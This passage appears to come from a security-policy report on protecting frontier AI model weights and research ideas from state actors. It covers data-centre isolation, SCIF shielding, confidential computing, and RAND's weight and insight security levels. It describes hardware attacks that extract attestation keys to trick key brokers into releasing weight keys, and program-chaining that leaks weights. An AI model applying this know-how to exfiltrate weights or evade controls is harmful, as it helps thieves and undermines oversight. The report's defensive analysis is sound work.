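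AI could also help the remaining staff. The commenter who described employees' threats to leave thought staff might accept secure methods if having an AI do a task was easier or faster than doing it themselves. A model could prepare an access request, test code before someone signs it, or write a replacement for a software package the lab no longer trusts.

Whether automation reduces the slowdown from isolation depends on how much of the work still requires people. Suppose an experiment needs eight days of work by models and two days by people. If isolation doubles the time people need, the experiment takes 12 days instead of 10, or 20 percent longer. If better models then do their part ten times faster, the experiment takes 2.8 days on an open network and 4.8 days on an isolated one, or 71 percent longer. The delay is still two days, but the lab loses a much larger share of its potential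 speed. A country that requires isolation faces the same loss relative to rivals that have similar models but don't require it.

The lab could remove the delay by letting AI approve the work, but it would then depend on the models it is trying to guard against. It would be better to require human checks only for code that enters the enclave, since experiments can run without full review on the confined machines outside it.

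Automated researchers also need a steady supply of outside material, including new papers, new tools and realistic practice tasks, some of which involve the live internet. If a lab brings in a million documents and its software flags 1 percent of them, one person would need about four weeks to check the flagged documents at one minute each. The draft standard lets the lab check a sample instead, but some hostile data may then get through. Older or narrower data would be safer but might produce worse models.

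More automated research also means more experiments, and each one needs chips inside the secure area. The burden of isolation could therefore shift from researchers' time to spending on buildings and equipment.

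## Whether isolation is compatible with hyperscale training and public use

Most SCIFs are rooms or office suites, but the machines that train the largest AI models fill campuses that have their own electrical substations. A developer that wanted to isolate those machines would have to apply rules written for offices to very large industrial sites.

### How much there is to enclose

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI site. Its computers can draw 1,246 megawatts, about one and a half times the average demand of San Diego. The table compares it with two other large sites. An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

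| Site and main users | Power for computers | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Cost so far | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI, Anthropic) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | $35.8 billion in June, at 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | Complete |

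These are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says about 80 percent of its power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

Abilene's eight computer buildings have about 485,000 square feet each, or 3.9 million in total. According to ENR, a construction magazine, each building has four data halls with room for 500 racks each, so the site has room for 16,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* counts 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips there, in addition to older chips. New Carlisle has even more chips, though each is less powerful. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying in October 2025 that about 500,000 were running, which is consistent with the first seven buildings. At the same ratio of chips to computing capacity, the 18 buildings now in use would hold more than 1.3 million.

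Any building plan also has to allow for growth. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Guards, repairs and inspections

Guards, fences and checkpoints should scale well to large sites, because a site's perimeter grows more slowly than its area. A site with three times the area needs a fence only about 1.7 times as long if it has the same shape.

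Disconnecting the network should scale well too. Most traffic in a training cluster passes between its own chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that there may be too much of it for normal monitoring tools. This makes controls at the outer boundary more valuable, since far less data crosses it and the developer can still check or limit that data. The developer would lose remote support from suppliers, so it would need more technicians and spare parts on site.

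Those technicians would be busy, because hardware in the densest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. At that rate, Abilene's 302,400 newest chips would have about 140 interruptions a day. Many would need only a restart. Even if each one required two vetted people in the room for an hour, the work would fill about 36 eight-hour shifts a day, which a company that has spent $31 billion on a site can afford.

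RAND's weekly check for drill holes and swapped cables is also possible at this size. If two inspectors spent ten minutes on each of 16,000 racks, the site would need about 130 full-time inspectors. The harder part might be finding that many people who could pass the vetting and stay attentive while checking nearly identical racks.

### Builders, shielding and chips

Construction crews are harder to control. In w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, the builder says that 7,000 tradespeople came to the site every day. A worker could hide a device in the walls before any weights arrive. Soviet workers built so many listening devices into a new US embassy in Moscow that the United States stopped the work in 1985, and American crews later replaced the top floors.

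Developers also open the first buildings while crews are still working on the others. Thiergart and colleagues would require any of those crews entering finished secure rooms to have an escort vetted at the company's highest level. One escort for every five workers would mean 1,400 escorts at Abilene. A developer could avoid most of this escorting by fencing off each finished building, but it would still have to supervise the crews while they built the secure shell.

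There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of shielding a data centre of this size to stop radio signals from leaking out. Each $100 per square foot spent on shielding would add about $390 million to the cost of Abilene's buildings, or 1.2 percent of the site's estimated cost. At $1,000 per square foot, shielding would add about 12 percent. That would be expensive, but cost alone probably wouldn't rule it out.

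Cooling is a bigger problem at some sites, such as New Carlisle, which uses outside air. If that air warms by 15°C, carrying away 1,037 megawatts of heat takes about 57,000 cubic metres of air a second. With air moving at three metres a second, each of the 18 buildings would need more than 1,000 square metres of intake vents and about as much for the outlets. Metal honeycomb panels let air through while blocking radio waves, but someone would have to fit and test them over every opening. A site that removes heat through pipes of liquid has much smaller openings to shield.

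Shielding would also slow construction. At Abilene, crews enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks by hanging 672 prefabricated panels, according to ENR. The 100-decibel shielding in the draft standard needs radio-tight joints, because signals escape through narrow gaps. If shielding added seven months and a competitor kept up with the record trend, the competitor could have twice the capacity when the shielded site opened.

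A remote campus may need less shielding than a city office because it has more open land around its buildings. At Abilene, buildings cover only about a tenth of the land. In open space, a radio signal is about 34 decibels weaker at 500 metres than at 10 metres. Distance makes eavesdropping from a van on the public road much harder, but it doesn't help if the receiver is inside the fence. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how much credit to give a site for its surroundings.

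They would also have companies inspect critical hardware before use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. At half an hour per chip, inspecting Abilene's B300s would keep about 75 people busy for a year. An X-ray can show an extra part on a circuit board, but it is unlikely to show a small change among the billions of transistors inside a chip. Some more thorough tests destroy the chip, so a company could use them only on a sample. It is therefore possible to inspect every component at the site superficially, but the developer would still have to trust the manufacturer.

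### What current standards leave out

A developer can't settle these questions by following an existing standard. In their July 2026 draft for NIST, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards or guidelines specifically for AI data centre security. The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, so it doesn't address whether a training site needs a SCIF-like shell. It notes that high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, and that some training data may need a physical air gap.

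In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation reviewed how well the most widely used security standards suit a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training. They don't define model weights as a distinct asset to protect, and they don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of the model that a training run saves so that it can restart after a failure. These copies are portable, and a site with frequent failures has to save them often. A developer could guard the finished weights carefully but leave dozens of nearly finished copies on ordinary storage.

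Another gap is the management network. Each server has a small controller that lets administrators restart it, change its settings and update its built-in software remotely. An attacker who reaches these controllers can spread through the whole cluster below the level that most security software monitors. Isolation keeps outsiders away from the controllers, but it doesn't stop a dishonest administrator or malware that someone carries in. The foundation wants operators to treat this network as one of the most sensitive parts of the site.

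The foundation also found that data centre standards for unclassified settings rarely recommend enough protection against electronic emissions. A commercial security certificate is therefore little evidence that a site could withstand a capable state. Until a dedicated standard exists, a developer has to choose its own combination of SCIF rules and ordinary controls, and its customers and the government have no agreed way to check the result.

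### Training one model at several sites

Developers want to link sites because one place may not have enough electricity. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that the sites can train a model together almost in real time. They warn that attackers can intercept or alter the traffic on such long connections.

The draft SL5 standard forbids direct network links between weight enclaves and keeps each enclave in "a single physical facility". If that means one building, the limit is severe, because an average Abilene building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than the largest site in the world had in September 2024. But the draft also has rules for protecting enclave cables that run between buildings, which suggests that a facility could be a whole campus. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*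 describes a Wisconsin supercomputer with a single network joining hundreds of thousands of chips across three buildings, which could be one enclave only if a facility can span several buildings.

A single campus might be large enough for the biggest training runs of the next few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. No site is that big yet, but Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A company whose chips are spread over several smaller sites would have more trouble isolating its training.

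Such a company would have to move a lot of data between its sites. Usually, each site works on part of a batch of training text and calculates how every weight should change. The sites then average their results before starting the next step. Each site's result is about as large as the model, or 2 TB for a trillion weights.

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives enough detail to estimate how often this happens. Training took about 54 days and, judging by the batch sizes, roughly 240,000 steps, or one every 20 seconds. If two sites trained a trillion-weight model at that pace, each would have to send the other 2 TB every 20 seconds, which needs a link of 800 gigabits a second.

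The sites can exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small models, this worked about as well as exchanging results at every step. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging results only once a day, on encrypted drives, though they call the idea speculative.

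| Exchange | Data each site sends in a day | What couriers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (20 seconds) | 8,600 TB | Make a delivery every 20 seconds |
| Every 500 steps (2.8 hours) | 17 TB | Make eight or nine deliveries a day |
| Once a day (4,300 steps) | 2 TB | Carry one drive each way |

The drives are big enough, since a single 30 TB drive could hold a day's data in the second case. Couriers are too slow for the usual method, because a training run of 240,000 steps would take more than 650 years if each step had to wait a day for a delivery. With daily exchanges, the sites would work separately for about nine times as many steps between exchanges as in DiLoCo's main tests, and no developer appears to have published a frontier model trained that way.

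Reinforcement learning may suit couriers better because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks. One enclave could update the model and send a fresh copy to the others each day, and they would send back their attempts as text. The attempts would come from a version of the model at least a day old, which could make training less effective.

A fast cable would remove the delay, but also the protection of an output cap. A link that carries 2 TB every 20 seconds can carry the entire model in that time. The developer would then depend on the encryption and on equally good security at the other end. Couriered drives have a similar problem, because each one contains a file as large as the model. RAND's SL5 rules would not allow the drives, since everything leaving the isolated network is limited to 50 GB a month. At that rate, a single exchange would take more than three years.

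### Answering the public

A model can be trained on a disconnected network, but public use requires a connection to receive customers' questions and return answers. A link with a strict output cap would be far too slow for a popular product.

A widely used model may also run in many places. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six large sites whose chips belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack, though it doesn't say which sites hold the weights of released models. Each site holding a model's weights would need SCIF-level physical protection if that model required SL5.

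RAND would exempt these sites from network isolation if they kept the weights in its proposed sealed modules. These modules would have to be much larger than the ones banks use to store keys. A B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, so a 2 TB model needs at least seven chips just to hold its weights. Companies often install these chips in racks of 72, and if each rack were one sealed module, Abilene's B300s would make 4,200 modules.

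At the failure rate Meta reported, each of those modules would have about one interruption a month. A technician can open an ordinary rack and replace a part, but a sealed module would probably have to erase the weights when opened and return to the isolated network after the repair to have them reloaded. Spare chips could keep a module working through a few failures. RAND's idea still looks sound at this scale, but the module would be more like a small sealed data centre than a device a company could buy and plug in.

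Until such modules exist, a company could protect its lead by isolating only the models it has not released. If every model spent six months in an enclave before release, a state that could steal weights from the public servers would still be six months behind. This approach does much less to prevent misuse, because the state would eventually get each released model and could remove its safeguards. When deciding whether to release a model, the company should therefore assume that a capable state may soon have the weights.

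Releasing a model also means taking a very large file out of the enclave. Reviewers can't tell by looking whether a file of numbers is the approved model or a compressed copy of a better one. They could compare the file's digital fingerprint with one recorded when training finished, though malware might have altered the file before then.

A safer option would be to keep the best model inside permanently and train a weaker public model outside on its answers. Ten billion tokens of answers would be about 40 GB, which fits within one month of RAND's SL5 allowance. Customers would get a somewhat worse product, and a thief who broke into the public servers would get only the weaker model. The company would have to screen the answers carefully, since they could pass on to the public model abilities that the company wanted to keep inside.

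### Classified clouds

The US government already runs commercial cloud software on isolated networks. Amazon opened a cloud region for Top Secret work in 2014, under a CIA contract reportedly worth $600 million. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network without internet access for US intelligence agencies. The work took 18 months, and about 10,000 people could in principle use the model.

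More companies are entering this market. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI labs, plans to run its platform in SCIF-accredited data centres. Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle the accreditation and secure design. Constantin describes the constraint as clearance rather than chips.

These projects show that a company can move a modern AI system onto an isolated network and keep it running there. They are weaker evidence about training, because Microsoft installed a model that OpenAI had already trained elsewhere. OpenAI also kept serving the same model to the public from connected machines. The isolated copy's users were government staff with access to secure networks, so Microsoft didn't have to connect those networks to the public.

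El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is a better test of size. It has about 44,500 accelerator chips, draws roughly 30 megawatts and does classified work on nuclear weapons. Colossus 2 can draw about 40 times as much power, but a single Abilene building would draw only about three times as much, so an isolated room for a single research model would not be a large step beyond what the government has already built.

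The gap may narrow. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, with construction due to start in 2026. The project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. Amazon plans to divide this capacity between its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work and is connected to the internet. It has not said how much will be isolated.

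## Whether confidential computing can replace a guarded, isolated building

Guards and disconnected networks protect weights by keeping people and data away from the machines that hold them. Confidential computing would make access to those machines matter much less, because the weights would be readable only inside the chips. If a lab could trust the chips completely, it could run its best model in a rented data center, on a connected network, with staff it had never vetted.

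### From an encrypted file to an answer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the protected part of a chip. Thiergart and colleagues describe the steps the AI chips in a weight enclave would have to carry out, and NVIDIA describes a similar sequence for its own products.

1. The lab sends the weights to the server in encrypted form. The server's operating system doesn't have the key, and neither does the company that runs the server.
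2. The chip starts up and records which built-in software it has loaded. It signs this record with a secret key that the manufacturer put into the hardware. This step is called remote attestation.
3. A separate system, the key broker, checks the signature and the record. If both are in order, it sends the decryption key into the chip's protected memory.
4. The chip blocks the rest of the server from reading that memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It accepts only programs that the lab has signed.
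5. The chip encrypts the answer before it gives the server access again. Chips that share a model also encrypt whatever they send each other.

If every step worked, a hacker or dishonest administrator who fully controlled the server could switch it off, but that control would not help them copy the model.

The protection depends on the signature in the second step because the broker can't see the chip. Anyone who can forge that signature can pose as a genuine chip and ask for the key.

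### RAND's three conditions

RAND put confidential computing in SL4 before the versions for AI chips were ready because its experts overwhelmingly supported it, but it set three conditions. The hardware must resist physical attack, which the AI chips of 2024 did not. It must create the key to the weights inside the protected area and keep the key there. It must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answer.

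NVIDIA's sequence doesn't obviously meet the second condition, because the key starts with the broker. The broker can also run on protected hardware, but a lab that runs one model on thousands of chips has to get the key to all of them, and each place that handles the key is another target.

RAND recommended confidential computing for machines that were already in a separate room behind a hardware limit on output. Its experts' enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that confidential computing could replace those measures.

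### What Nvidia's chips protect now

Confidential computing still has support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranked it fourth in importance, based on the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, though it was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Most of the work so far covers running finished models, but training and its checkpoints need the same protection.

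Thiergart and colleagues found two technical gaps in the AI chips on sale in March 2026, apart from the lack of protection against physical attack. The first is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. One Nvidia software release requires a processor with Intel's or AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE), so a lab using that release has to trust Intel's or AMD's security as well as Nvidia's.

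The second gap is that an attacker may be able to extract weights by combining permitted operations. Suppose one approved program copies a block of weights into working memory, and another sends out the contents of working memory as an answer. Both are harmless in their normal order, but an attacker who controls the server could run the second right after the first and receive weights instead of an answer.

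Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The chip could reject any sequence of operations that the lab hasn't approved, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Or the lab could merge many small programs into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks data. The lab could do this without the manufacturer's help, but the software would be harder to write. The SL5 Task Force doesn't know whether either method is practical for training or for research on a model's inner workings.

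Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections across a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, and VentureBeat called it the first platform to do so. It had entered production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Its main processors are Nvidia's own, so a lab no longer has to trust Intel or AMD. But those processors are still part of the protected area, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that stay secure even if the rest of the server is compromised.

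NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also describes a "bare-metal" option for AI labs, in which the lab operates and checks the machines itself and doesn't have to trust the data centre's owner. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed. At a site as expensive as Abilene, losing the other 2 percent would waste about $620 million of equipment, which is probably acceptable for a model that a state wants to steal. NVIDIA doesn't claim in the document that the rack can withstand someone who opens it.

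A lab that uses several kinds of chip has a further problem, because its weights are only as safe as the least secure chip that handles them. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and Jang noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing.

### Breaking trusted hardware for less than $1,000

Physical attacks on these protections are cheap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated the TEEs in recent Intel and AMD server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, which hobbyists could buy second-hand. Earlier work had priced a similar set-up at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server's memory and control of its operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quoted a report that the attack takes three minutes.

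The researchers spied on encrypted memory, but its encryption always turns the same data into the same scrambled text, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeats and work out secrets from them. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. The weakness is a reason for caution about Vera Rubin, since encrypting a connection doesn't protect it if the encryption is weak, although Chuang and colleagues did not test Nvidia's own processors.

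The researchers obtained the secret keys that Intel machines use for attestation, including from machines with every security update installed. They could use such a key to sign false reports about any computer. They then ran work on an unprotected Nvidia chip and passed Nvidia's check by presenting another machine's attestation as their own. The Hacker News (2025) quoted them as saying the stolen keys could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. They demonstrated the attack on cryptocurrency services and small AI applications, and did not steal a frontier model's weights.

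A thief may never have to enter the AI lab's building. A foreign intelligence service could buy a server with the right processor, extract the processor's key in its own laboratory, and use it to pose as a genuine protected machine to the lab's key broker. A broker that accepts any genuine processor would then send the service the key that decrypts the weights. The service would still need the encrypted file, but labs may guard that file less carefully because it is encrypted.

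Two related attacks needed even cheaper equipment.

| Attack | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, late 2024 | About $10 | Access to protected memory on AMD servers | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Security advisories, but no easy fix |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and other secret keys from Intel and AMD servers | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |

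KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Britain, says the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. The university says attackers could get that access through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. A spy could also install the attack device before the server is delivered. According to Schneier's post, Battering RAM works only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with the current type.

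SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD did not appear concerned about Battering RAM, because it requires physical access. SC Media reported that neither intended to release a fix for TEE.fail, and Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. This position is defensible for companies whose customers mostly use large commercial data centres, but it relies on someone else to prevent physical access to the hardware.

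Chuang and colleagues similarly suggest that users verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or give secrets only to particular processors they know are in secure places. An AI lab could easily keep a list of such processors, since it knows which chips it has installed. The list would stop the spy with a server at home, and guards would protect the listed chips.

Guards can't deal with every flaw in trusted hardware, because a hacker who has taken over a server could exploit a software flaw from another country. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated one of AMD's protections without special equipment, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. In early 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their built-in software, which could let an attacker load a malicious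 update.

### A sealed module for weights

Gekker and colleagues don't expect ordinary trusted execution environments (TEEs) to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Even the best TEEs depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. The team proposes a secure weight module, a more detailed version of the sealed device that RAND suggested in 2024. Sella Nevo led the RAND report and is a senior author of the new one, so the two proposals aren't independent. The leaders who set the priorities ranked the module eighth in importance.

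The module would hold the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and no way to run general-purpose programs. One part of its memory would store the weights, which the lab could write only once. A separate part would hold questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two parts without letting the weights pass into the second, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. Because the module would be much simpler than an ordinary AI chip, engineers might prove mathematically that parts of it work as intended.

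The enclosure is one of the hardest parts to build. RAND asked for one that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices, but the standard has only four levels. Gekker and colleagues say the standard was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind, so the module needs a new specification. The module would have to detect intrusion, erase its secrets, and resist attacks that measure its power use or radio emissions. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance of this quality will take 18 months to four years to develop. If work started in July 2026, it would finish between January 2028 and July 2030.

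The module would also have to stop attackers from using its answers to copy the model. It could return only the most likely words, hide the model's reasoning or add a little noise, but Gekker and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet established which limits are enough.

Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. The first version would run only finished models, so the lab would still have to train them somewhere else. A company that might automate its own research in 2027 can't plan on having the module in time.

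### Guards, shielding and the network

Someone who can spend a few minutes at an open server can defeat the confidential computing protections in many of the machines that labs use today. A lab with weights that a state badly wants therefore has to control who reaches its servers, and confidential computing can't replace a guarded building. The researchers had to attach a device to the memory to carry out these attacks, so their results provide little evidence about whether the building also needs other SCIF features, such as soundproof walls or radio shielding.

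Some companies use confidential computing to put weights in buildings they don't control. NVIDIA's examples include Dell and SpaceXAI, which use it to protect models on customers' own premises. This may be reasonable for a model that will soon be out of date, but it would be reckless for one that needs SL5, because the customer could open the server at leisure.

Physical attacks are a much weaker reason to disconnect the network. A spy who has extracted a 256-bit key can write it down as 64 characters and doesn't need a network to get it out. Disconnection does help against TEE.fail in one way, because the attack also requires control of the operating system. On a connected network, a hacker abroad could take over the operating system while a bribed technician attached the device. On an isolated network, the technician would need malware or a second accomplice inside. A narrow link that accepts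 only simple requests would make the hacker's part nearly as difficult as isolation would.

Software flaws like CacheWarp are a better argument for disconnection because attackers can exploit them without physical access. Unreported flaws of this kind made RAND doubt connected systems in general, and a lab can't assume that a chip maker's code is free of them.

Sealed modules would weaken the case for disconnecting a site from the network but not the case for guarding it, because RAND's exception for such modules applies only to network isolation. Until they exist, the confidential computing chips now on sale are probably most useful at guarded sites that serve the public. The lab can't disconnect those sites, so it needs another way to obstruct a hacker who takes over a server.

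## Whether protecting weights is enough if research ideas leak

Secure chips, output caps and guarded buildings work best for protecting something large that stays in one place, but few research ideas are like that. A rival that learns how a developer made its best model could train its own without stealing the weights.

AI companies already guard this kind of knowledge. Before the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that some of the removed points were hard to describe without revealing them.

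### Why ideas are hard to lock up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND identify three kinds of algorithmic insights: better ways to train a model, cheap improvements made after training, and ways to run a finished model faster or get better answers from it. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop said that even the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal.

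Some research ideas become visible as soon as a product that uses them goes on sale. RAND's example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI previewed its first one in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own in January 2025. A shielded building could have hidden the details of OpenAI's method, but not the basic idea.

### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

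RAND held the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists took part, half of them in writing, and the team also interviewed eight experts. They identified 44 ways to steal an idea. RAND's earlier report on weights listed 38 of them, and the other six mostly involve watching, listening to or talking with people.

One of the new methods is elicitation, where a spy draws out information through friendly conversation. Someone at a conference dinner might ask a researcher what her team has tried recently. She may not realise that a failed experiment is a secret, although knowing about it could save a rival months of work. Former employees, who take what they know to their next job, are another new entry.

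Bugging a room is also more useful for stealing ideas than for stealing weights. A single recorded meeting may contain a whole idea, but a hidden microphone can help a weight thief only indirectly, such as by picking up a password. RAND cites a 2004 case in which Australian agents, posing as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor, bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

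This is why the participants ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the most serious threat. A company can't limit what its staff say outside work. The participants also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

The ranking is based on security specialists' judgement rather than a count of real thefts. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The ranking does fit the best-known public case, in which Linwei Ding took documents, not weights, from Google.

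### What RAND's top level requires

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels (SLs) for weights. A company has to protect its weights first and then add the measures that protect ideas. It can choose a different level for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas.

The main principle is to divide research into compartments, so that someone who breaks into one doesn't learn everything. RAND illustrates this with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe.

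| Level | Main additions | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Good ordinary company security | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | The other team's leader sends her a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, and monitoring of what passes between them | A researcher from the other compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer |
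| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, radio shielding, soundproof rooms and travel approval | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked |
| ISL5 | Isolated sites built to SCIF standards, with cleared staff and separate suppliers | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a reviewed summary reaches her on a drive under a two-person rule |

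At ISL5, nobody may work on the protected ideas remotely or discuss them outside approved areas, even in private conversation. The company restricts travel, especially to places where a foreign service might approach its staff, and might also require people to live on or next to the site. RAND describes these measures as what a company would probably need to keep an idea from a top-priority state operation, not as a recommendation to any particular company.

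The scheme includes special buildings at a lower security level for ideas than for weights. RAND thought a company could reach SL4 for weights without SCIF-like protection, but for ideas, ISL4 already includes shielding and soundproof rooms.

### Who wants the shielded rooms

The participants agreed on the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2, the importance of compartments and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about shielded, soundproofed facilities. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these essential against states, while some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money. RAND doesn't say how many people were on each side.

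Both groups may be generalising from what they have seen. Intelligence veterans may know of attacks that remain classified, but many have spent their careers in SCIFs. Cybersecurity specialists mostly investigate stolen passwords and software flaws, and would rarely hear about a microphone hidden in a wall.

The veterans' case for a SCIF-like facility is stronger for ideas than for weights because soundproofing protects conversations. But the threat that worried participants most is only a limited reason to build one, since researchers can reveal ideas at a conference dinner elsewhere and a recruited employee is allowed inside. Travel rules and limits on which research each employee can see address those dangers more directly than shielding does.

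People also disagreed about whether protecting research ideas was worth the loss of productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strict security would reduce productivity and that it was needed to stop a state.

### Two opposite conclusions

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that securing research ideas was more urgent than securing weights, because labs were already discovering the methods that later, far more powerful models would use. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be outdated, but a thief could use the next training method for years. He expected secret methods to give a lab the same advantage as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, and he wanted all research staff to work in SCIFs.

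He also thought labs could protect these secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough, and the lab could vet and monitor them. He pointed to trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. This is encouraging evidence that labs could keep secrets from commercial rivals, but much weaker evidence that they could keep them from foreign intelligence services.

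A sceptic can conclude from the same facts that a highly secure facility for weights is a poor investment. If the ideas will leak anyway, a rival can soon train an equivalent model, and the expensive building will have gained the developer only a few months. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, gives some reasons to expect leaks. People move between companies all the time and take secrets with them. Dividing up information also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake or solve a problem, which may slow the developer's own research.

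Which conclusion is right depends on how much a rival gains from ideas, and on what else it needs to use them.

### What a year of ideas is worth

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs each year to train a model of the same ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate of about threefold a year, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put it at about sixfold. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for developers catching up with an ability that someone else has already reached. A commenter on the paper objected that most of that result comes from a few unusually wasteful models, such as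 Grok 3.

The table shows how much more computing power a rival would need to match a model if the rival's methods were six months or a year out of date.

| Estimated yearly gain | Six months behind | One year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 times as much | 3 times as much |
| 6-fold | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 16-fold to 60-fold | 4 to 8 times | 16 to 60 times |

Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on chips tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. A year's worth of leaked ideas would cancel out that increase, even by the lowest estimate of their value.

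These figures overstate the value of secrecy because they include ideas that anyone can read about. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against its training data both made a huge difference. Researchers published both. If published work and independent discovery supplied half of a sixfold annual gain (in multiplicative terms), secret ideas would account for the other half, or about 2.4-fold a year.

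An idea may also help a small developer less than a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A thief with few chips might test the stolen method, see almost no benefit and drop it.

### What isolating the weights still buys

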